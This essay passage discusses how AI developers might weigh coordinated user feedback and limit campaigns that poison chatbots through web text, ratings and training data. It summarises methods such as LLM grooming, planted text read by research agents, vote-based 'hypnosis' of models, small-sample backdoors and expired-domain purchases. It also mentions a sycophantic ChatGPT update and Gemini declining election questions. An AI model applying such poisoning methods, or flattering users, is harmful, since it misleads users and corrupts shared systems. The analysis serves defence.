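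Jury theorems don't address this, since they concern only whether a group reaches the correct decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some decisions, such as judgments of taste, may have no correct answer, and that a question can be ambiguous. In a presidential election, voters may be judging who would best serve the public or saying whom they prefer. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's medical advice is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the advice was accurate or that it was reassuring.

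Correlation does matter for wishes when a few people stand in for many. If the 500 blind users are all the blind users there are, the developer should count each of them. If they are part of a panel that represents a million users, their weight should depend on whether their share of the panel matches their share of all users. Suppose that organized users make up 500 of 10,000 panel members but only 0.1% of all users. The developer can correct for this by giving each a weight of about 0.02, so that together they count for as much as ten ordinary members. If they make up 5% of all users, they need no discount, however closely they coordinate.

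### Who gains from organizing

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to expect such imbalances. Anyone who works for a shared goal bears the full burden of her effort but gets only a small part of the benefit. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can therefore organize more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. If organized groups report and others don't, the result will favour these small groups.

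Suppose a change to the assistant is worth $100 to each of 500 people and costs each of 9,500 others $10. The change does more harm than good, since the losses total $95,000 and the gains $50,000. But if all 500 vote and only 2% of the others do, the change passes by 500 to 190. If the organized group counted as the square root of its size, about 22 votes, the change would fail.

However, the discount depends on how people are linked, not on how much they have at stake. If the change were worth $300 to each of the 500, they would gain $150,000 in total, and the discount would block a change that does more good than harm. The problem arises because 9,310 people didn't vote, and a developer could address that by asking a random sample of users.

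Organizing is also how people with little power make themselves heard. Solanki and colleagues describe coordinated changes to training data, such as the job applicants' shared résumé tag, as a way for users, citizens and workers to steer AI systems "from below". They argue that a firm can comply with privacy law and still act in socially irresponsible ways, and that making its AI trustworthy can conflict with its commercial goals. A firm that discounts correlated data removes this form of pressure.

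The developer also has a stake in who counts as coordinated. If it discounts people who were told how to rate, then to be consistent it must first discount its own hired raters, such as those who trained InstructGPT.

Freedom of association is another objection to discounting coordinated input. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects peaceful association, including the right to join a trade union. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama couldn't make the NAACP, a civil rights organization, hand over its membership lists, because exposure could deter people from belonging. These rules mainly restrict governments, and a discount doesn't stop anyone from joining a group. But applying a discount requires much the same information about membership, and it puts members at a disadvantage. If a group of 500 counts as 22 votes, each member has about 0.04 of a vote and could get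 a full vote by leaving the group or hiding her membership.

Such a penalty would fall hardest on close-knit communities. Take 500 people from a small immigrant community who share news and advice, with a correlation of 0.5 between their reports. Their effective number is 2, compared with about 83 for 500 people who hardly know each other and whose reports have a correlation of 0.01. This difference is reasonable when the reports are evidence about a fact, but when they express wishes, a person would lose influence because her neighbours are like her. A well-funded campaign can avoid the penalty by recruiting people who appear unrelated.

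The Gitcoin interviews by Miller and colleagues offer some evidence for both sides. Three round managers called the plain rule's bias towards popular projects unfair. But another said the rounds were partly meant to build a community, and one who liked the plain rule said it made people feel heard. Yet another thought popularity corrects itself, because projects that attract attention without delivering lose their support.

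### How much a bloc should weigh

Political institutions have long had to decide how much weight to give groups of different sizes. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed that each country's vote in an assembly of nations should be proportional to the square root of its population.

Penrose reasoned that a citizen influences the assembly only if her vote decides her country's result and her country's vote decides the assembly's. If a country's N citizens vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, her chance of deciding the national result is about √(2/(πN)). This is 0.08% among a million voters and 0.008% among a hundred million. For citizens of both countries to have the same influence, the larger country needs ten times the weight, although it has a hundred times the population.

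The table compares this rule with others. Each row sets the weight of a bloc of 100 people to 1.

| Rule | 100 members | 10,000 members | 1,000,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per member | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Penrose's square root | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| One vote per bloc, as in the UN General Assembly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number with ρ = 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For large groups, the effective number is almost the same as one vote per bloc. Connection-oriented quadratic voting follows the square root.

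However, Penrose's argument is a poor reason to apply that square root to a coalition. It assumes that citizens vote independently and that a delegate casts the whole country's vote for one side, even if 49% of citizens disagreed. Members of a coalition don't vote independently, and they report separately, so nobody's dissent disappears. The assumption of independence is doubtful even for countries, since Gelman and colleagues found that as electorates grow, margins in real elections shrink far more slowly than it implies. If opinion in a country of N citizens swings as a whole, a citizen's chance of deciding the result is proportional to 1/N, and equal influence requires votes in proportion to population.

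The square-root rule fits better when one organization reports for its members, such as a union that casts a single block vote. Poland proposed the rule for the Council of the European Union in 2007. The EU instead settled on a double majority, which requires most decisions to have the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. Like bridging, this requires broad support without reducing anyone's weight.

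### Hard cases

A developer might try to discount only illegitimate coordination. It could check whether people report something they don't believe, whether someone pays them, whether one party decides what they all report, or whether one person poses as several. The table applies these four tests to five cases.

| Case | False beliefs | Payment | Central control | False identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
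| A union votes to mark down answers that recommend layoffs | For members who lost the vote | No | Partly | No |
| A minister tells a church how to rate answers about religion | Usually not | No | Yes | No |
| A fan club floods a poll about its favourite singer | No | No | No | If fans open extra accounts |
| A developer hires raters and instructs them | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One person has ten AI agents rate answers | Not if she agrees with them | No | Yes | Unless she declares them |

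Payment and central control both describe the developer's own raters better than they describe the fan club. Hired raters are acceptable because the developer knows who instructed them. If a competitor secretly paid the same people to follow its instructions, they would still be paid and centrally controlled, but the developer would be wrong about whose judgment it was collecting. So the better test is whether the developer knows who is behind the reports, which a union can satisfy by announcing its campaign.

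A test of sincerity gets closer to what matters, but a developer can't observe what people believe. A union member who follows a decision she voted against reports something she disagrees with, yet she may sincerely think that members should stand together. Her report could look the same as one from a convinced colleague, a paid stranger or a fake account.

A rule against false identity is the easiest to defend. Counting one person's ten agents as one reporter doesn't discount her, since she gets the same weight as everyone else, and it requires no judgment about her opinions or friends. But the rule doesn't affect the other four cases unless someone opens extra accounts, and it depends on a personhood check.

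In several cases, how much coordinated reports should count depends on what they are used for. If the minister decides how the whole church answers a factual question, the developer has learned one person's judgment. If the question is how the assistant should talk about religion, each member who agrees with him has her own claim to be counted. The ten agents express one person's wishes, so they count once. As evidence they might count for slightly more, since ten judges as closely correlated as Kohli's would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Ten copies of one model would probably be equivalent to fewer than that.

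### Copies of options

A group can also gain influence by duplicating options instead of people. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as options that every voter ranks next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins. Tideman recalled winning a school election after he nominated his opponent's best friend.

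*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 12 voters. The options A₁ and A₂ could be two drafts of the same rule for the assistant.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A₁, A₂, B, C |
| 2 | A₂, A₁, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A₂, A₁ |
| 3 | C, A₂, A₁, B |

If the option with the most first places wins, B wins with four. Without A₂, A₁ would win with five, so B's supporters can gain by submitting a second draft of their opponents' rule. Single transferable voting avoids this by eliminating A₂ and passing its two votes to A₁, which wins after C is eliminated. However, nine of the 12 voters prefer A₂ to A₁, so this method picks the right group of clones but the less popular draft within it. Berker and colleagues study composition consistency, a stricter condition that also covers the choice between clones.

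Similar options are rarely perfect clones, meaning options that every voter ranks next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) examines three well-known voting rules under which removing one of two perfect clones doesn't change the result. It shows that with four or more options, the result can change under all three rules if a few voters rank something between the two. In data from Scottish elections, small deliberating groups and figure-skating judges, removing one of two similar options was less likely to change the result the closer they were to perfect clones.

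Near-duplicates also affect RLHF. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, explain that the standard method ranks answers in the same order as their average win rate against the other answers. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 80% of the time and A to C 40% of the time, and prefer C to B 55% of the time. A's average win rate is 60% and C's is 57.5%, so A ranks first. If somebody adds a reworded copy of C that raters like exactly as much, A's average falls to 53.3% and C's to 55%. C then ranks above A, although no rater has changed their preferences or reported twice.

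Procaccia and colleagues propose giving an answer less weight in training the more closely it resembles others. If C and its copy each have half a vote's weight as rivals, A ranks first again. They prove that a version of this method is robust to near-duplicates. In an experiment with one prompt and language models as raters, adding copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than theirs.

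Discounting duplicate answers avoids most of the objections to discounting people, since no rater loses influence when two copies of an answer share one answer's weight. The developer still has to distinguish duplicate answers from people who agree. If four people write the same demand in different words, as CoVal's participants could, merging the four texts into one criterion removes the extra options, but all four people should still count as its supporters.

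## Limiting a campaign's share, cost, speed and scope

Rules that discount similar reports need a list of reporters to compare, but most documented attempts to steer chatbots in 2025 and 2026 bypassed ratings and votes. The people behind them published text on the open web, where developers collect training data and chatbots look things up while answering.

### What campaigns have tried

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers at the American Sunlight Project call the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported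 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning. Nearly all the citations came from questions about details that no mainstream outlet had covered, a gap that researchers call a data void. They also note that NewsGuard used prompts designed to evade safety filters and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

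Later tests also suggest that publishing many articles achieves little by itself. The network's German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, but chatbots cited the network in only 2 of the 30 queries that the German broadcaster NDR tried, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time.

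Smaller efforts have done better on topics that few other people had written about. Before the US elections of November 2026, somebody set up 37 websites, ten of them posing as local newspapers, that mostly promoted Democratic candidates. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a test of 37 questions about the races. ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 answers, while Google's Gemini and Google Search never did. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five city council candidates in Michigan, it cited one of the sites every time. NPR asked each question only once, so the counts could change if the test were repeated.

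A Reddit group called r/poisonai plants absurd stories to mislead AI systems. In June 2026 its members posted that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and an imitation news site published the story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary then repeated it as fact, citing that site and an unrelated ABC News report. Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* reports that the Brave browser's AI assistant repeated it too. This probably worked because no credible outlet had covered Trump and rabies. Some group members complained that other models correctly called the story false.

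Advertisers use similar methods. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested AI agents that run many searches and then write a report. They added 13 words to one page that the agents often retrieve. Depending on the topic, the agents retrieved the added text in 57–76% of runs and cited it in 38–51% of reports. One added sentence recommended a restaurant near Austin, and the AI then recommended it to a user who asked for Mexican food there. The researchers only simulated these changes (404 Media, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*), so the test doesn't show whether Reddit's moderators would have removed the comments.

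Criminals may already be doing this. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* describes fake support pages that lead chatbots to give out fraudsters' phone numbers. The figure of 374 affected companies comes from the security firm that reported the campaign, and nobody has checked it independently.

These cases work mainly through search, but organized publishing can also influence a model through its training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues trained an open model further on articles coordinated by the Chinese state. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models also answered such questions more favourably in Chinese than in English. That difference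 could have other causes, and the state presumably wrote the articles for human readers. Messing, a co-author, says newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the models in the study did.

### Text without a verified author

A developer can't apply a per-person cap to web pages, because the program that collects them records text and an address, not whether one person wrote many pages or many people edited the same one. The developer can instead cap what each page or site contributes, but under a per-site cap, whoever set up the 37 websites would have had 37 times the limit.

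The developer therefore relies on other people's checks. Triedman told 404 Media that AI systems leave Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors to decide what to trust. Those checks can fail too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Pravda sites being cited as sources on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes.

Limits on a whole campaign don't need a named author for every report, though each of them needs some other information.

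### How large a share

If a coalition supplies at most a share β of the reports, it can move a clipped average by at most 2β, and no rule can guarantee an error much below β. A developer can therefore promise a conditional limit, such as "a shift of at most 0.1 if no campaign supplies more than 5% of the reports", but can't tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds.

A random audit can help a developer estimate how large a campaign's share of accounts could be. Suppose the developer investigates 300 accounts chosen at random and finds that none belongs to a campaign. If a campaign held 1% of all accounts, a sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so its share is probably lower. If investigators recognize only half of the campaign's accounts, the same result makes only shares above about 2% that unlikely. If the campaign's accounts always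 look genuine, the audit can't show how large its share is.

A campaign's overall share can also understate its share of the topic it targets. In CulturaX, a public collection of training text, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. A rule that tolerates 5% would be safe for the collection as a whole but not for the topic the state cares about. On a topic with little other coverage (a data void), such as a city council race, a campaign may supply almost all the text.

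For some attacks, share hardly matters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger phrase), regardless of the dataset's size. In a dataset of a billion documents, that is 0.000025%.

A developer can limit a campaign's share of ratings by choosing the raters, as X does when it asks some contributors to rate particular notes. But a campaign with 1% of the users still supplies about 15% of the ratings if 90% of its members respond and only 5% of other users do. The method also disadvantages honest groups, because users with an urgent complaint can't submit a rating unless the developer picks them.

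### What a shift costs

A cost limit makes a given shift expensive but not impossible. If n honest reports average 0, a campaign whose accounts all report 1 needs nd/(1 − d) accounts to move the average to d. With 10,000 honest reporters, moving the average to 0.05 takes about 526 accounts. The table multiplies that number by several prices per account.

| Price per account | 10,000 honest reporters | 1,000,000 honest reporters |
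|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 3 cents (hired people with accounts) | $4 to $16 | $421 to $1,579 |
| 10 cents (phone-verified fake account) | $53 | $5,263 |
| $5 (rented credential) | $2,630 | $263,160 |
| $20 (paid subscription) | $10,520 | $1,052,640 |

The first row uses a price of $0.80 to $3.00 for 100 real users to interact with a given profile, a range De Toni and colleagues cite from earlier research. Real people can be cheaper than fake accounts because they already have accounts and sell only a few clicks. Ratings that take more effort would cost more, but a personhood check wouldn't raise the price much, since real people can pass it.

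To set such a limit, the developer has to know the market price and what the shift is worth to the buyer. The developer also has to count only the honest reporters who report on that question. If only 200 people rate answers about a local dispute, 11 accounts are enough to cause the shift.

Charging everyone is a poor way to make campaigns more expensive. If a million honest reporters each had to pay $20, they would pay $20 million in total, while a campaign seeking a shift of 0.05 would pay about $1 million. Honest reporters would pay 19 times as much as that campaign whatever the fee. The charge would also exclude people who can't afford it. Checks that are easy for honest users and harder for suspicious accounts are fairer. Reddit, for example, told 404 Media that it will ask automated accounts that look "fishy" to verify that they are human.

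Cost limits are weakest for web text, because the cost of gaining influence depends little on how much text a campaign publishes. The Pravda network's 800,000 German articles seem to have had less influence than a few words would have on a page that AI agents already read.

### Time to notice

A speed limit caps how far each round of updates may move the model. If the limit is s and the developer needs m rounds to notice a campaign, the campaign can move the model by at most m × s before the developer undoes the change. For example, if the developer updates the shared assistant weekly, takes three weeks to notice a problem, and can accept a temporary shift of 0.03, the limit should be 0.01 a week.

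With a limit of 0.01 a week, a campaign of 500 people that could have moved the average by 0.1 in one week would need ten. The limit protects a model only if somebody is watching for slow changes. The campaign's best response is to be patient, because a slow push looks like a gradual change in what users want. In training, where small pushes can add up, 0.01 a week allows a drift of 0.52 in a year. The developer can prevent this by also limiting the model's total distance from the last version that staff reviewed.

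A ceiling on changes to the model's parameters isn't enough, since a small change there can reverse an answer. The developer would have to limit changes in behaviour, for example by requiring that no update change more than 1% of the answers to a fixed set of test questions. A campaign can still change behaviour that the test doesn't cover.

Limiting the speed of updates also delays the assistant's response to honest users. If their opinion shifts by 0.3, the assistant takes 30 weeks to catch up. Undoing an update also discards the honest feedback that went into it, unless the developer can separate that feedback from the campaign's.

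Two cases show why time matters. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes how Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after only 16 hours because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. In 2025 OpenAI began rolling back an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users after three days, which was a repair after the fact rather than a limit set in advance.

AI search has no training rounds to slow down, so a new page can change an answer as soon as the system finds it. The company can also correct the answer quickly, as DuckDuckGo did. A waiting period for new sites would be the nearest equivalent to slowing training. The operator of the 37 election websites set them all up on 15 September 2026, so a three-month wait would have kept them out until after the election. It would also have kept out an honest new local paper. Campaigns can avoid the wait by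 adding comments to old Reddit threads or by using old web addresses. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* cites a 2024 demonstration in which researchers bought expired domains that public datasets still referred to.

### Keeping input local

A scope limit restricts what a contribution can affect. The strictest scope limit lets a user's feedback change only her own version of the assistant, much as the per-user thresholds protected other people's video recommendations.

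Limiting the effect of each user's votes to her own version of a model would stop the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) from affecting anyone else. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and upvote or downvote answers. Because a model's answers vary at random, she can prompt it so that it sometimes produces the false claim she wants, then upvote those answers and downvote the others. Training on her votes changes the model for everyone. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts and false financial news, and to make the model write less secure code.

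But most users would lose the improvements that come from other people's corrections. The separation also fails if the developer later trains the shared model on conversations with the personal versions. Some behaviour, such as whether the assistant helps people harm others, can't be left to each user.

The other kind of scope limit prevents feedback from changing certain parts of a model's behavior. A developer might let ratings influence tone and length but not factual claims. Hillel and colleagues show that this separation is hard to maintain, since training on preferences changed what the model stated as fact as well as its style. Developers therefore have to test the protected parts after each update, and somebody has to decide beforehand what to protect. The limit also blocks corrections from honest users. If ratings can't affect medical answers, for example, patients who notice outdated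 advice can't correct it by rating it.

Companies already use such limits, mostly through rules that staff write. When NPR asked OpenAI about false narratives, the company pointed to its Model Spec, under which the assistant should rely on evidence from reliable sources. Some systems avoid a topic altogether. Gemini declined 7 of NPR's 37 election questions and referred the user elsewhere, and Microsoft's Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the queries it got wrong in the earlier test. Declining to answer prevents a system from repeating a campaign's claims, but it also leaves voters with honest questions without help.

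### One organization, one reporter

A developer could also cap each organization as if it were one reporter. But under the running example's cap of 0.01 per group, 500 people posing as ten unrelated groups of 50 can still move the average by 0.1 together.

Hiding a campaign gets around the cap just as splitting it does. A union that announces its campaign would have a tenth of the influence of a secret campaign of the same size, so the cap discourages the openness that would let a developer know who is behind the reports.

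These limits therefore depend on detection, which careless operators have so far made easier. The person or group behind the 37 websites registered all but one of them within eight minutes. At one point the ten fake local papers shared the same description, which included a note about a "content-sourcing workflow" that didn't exist yet. The operator later rewrote the descriptions to suit each area. A more careful operator could have spread the registrations over months. An honest newspaper chain might also register its local sites on the same day and use one template for all of them.

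Similar wording is another clue to coordination. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated text by looking for shared five-word sequences, which catches copies wherever they appear but misses thorough rewrites. Zhang and colleagues found simple methods of spotting planted text unreliable, because a planted sentence praising a restaurant looks like a genuine one.

Some companies try to detect coordination. Reddit says it uses language models to detect subtle patterns of fake behaviour and has caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, according to *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026). That figure is the company's own and doesn't show how many it missed. Meta told NPR that it filters the data its models learn from, but its published statement gives no numbers. De Toni and colleagues note that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms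 to assess the risk of coordinated manipulation. The duty they describe is to assess that risk, not to keep a campaign's influence below a stated limit.
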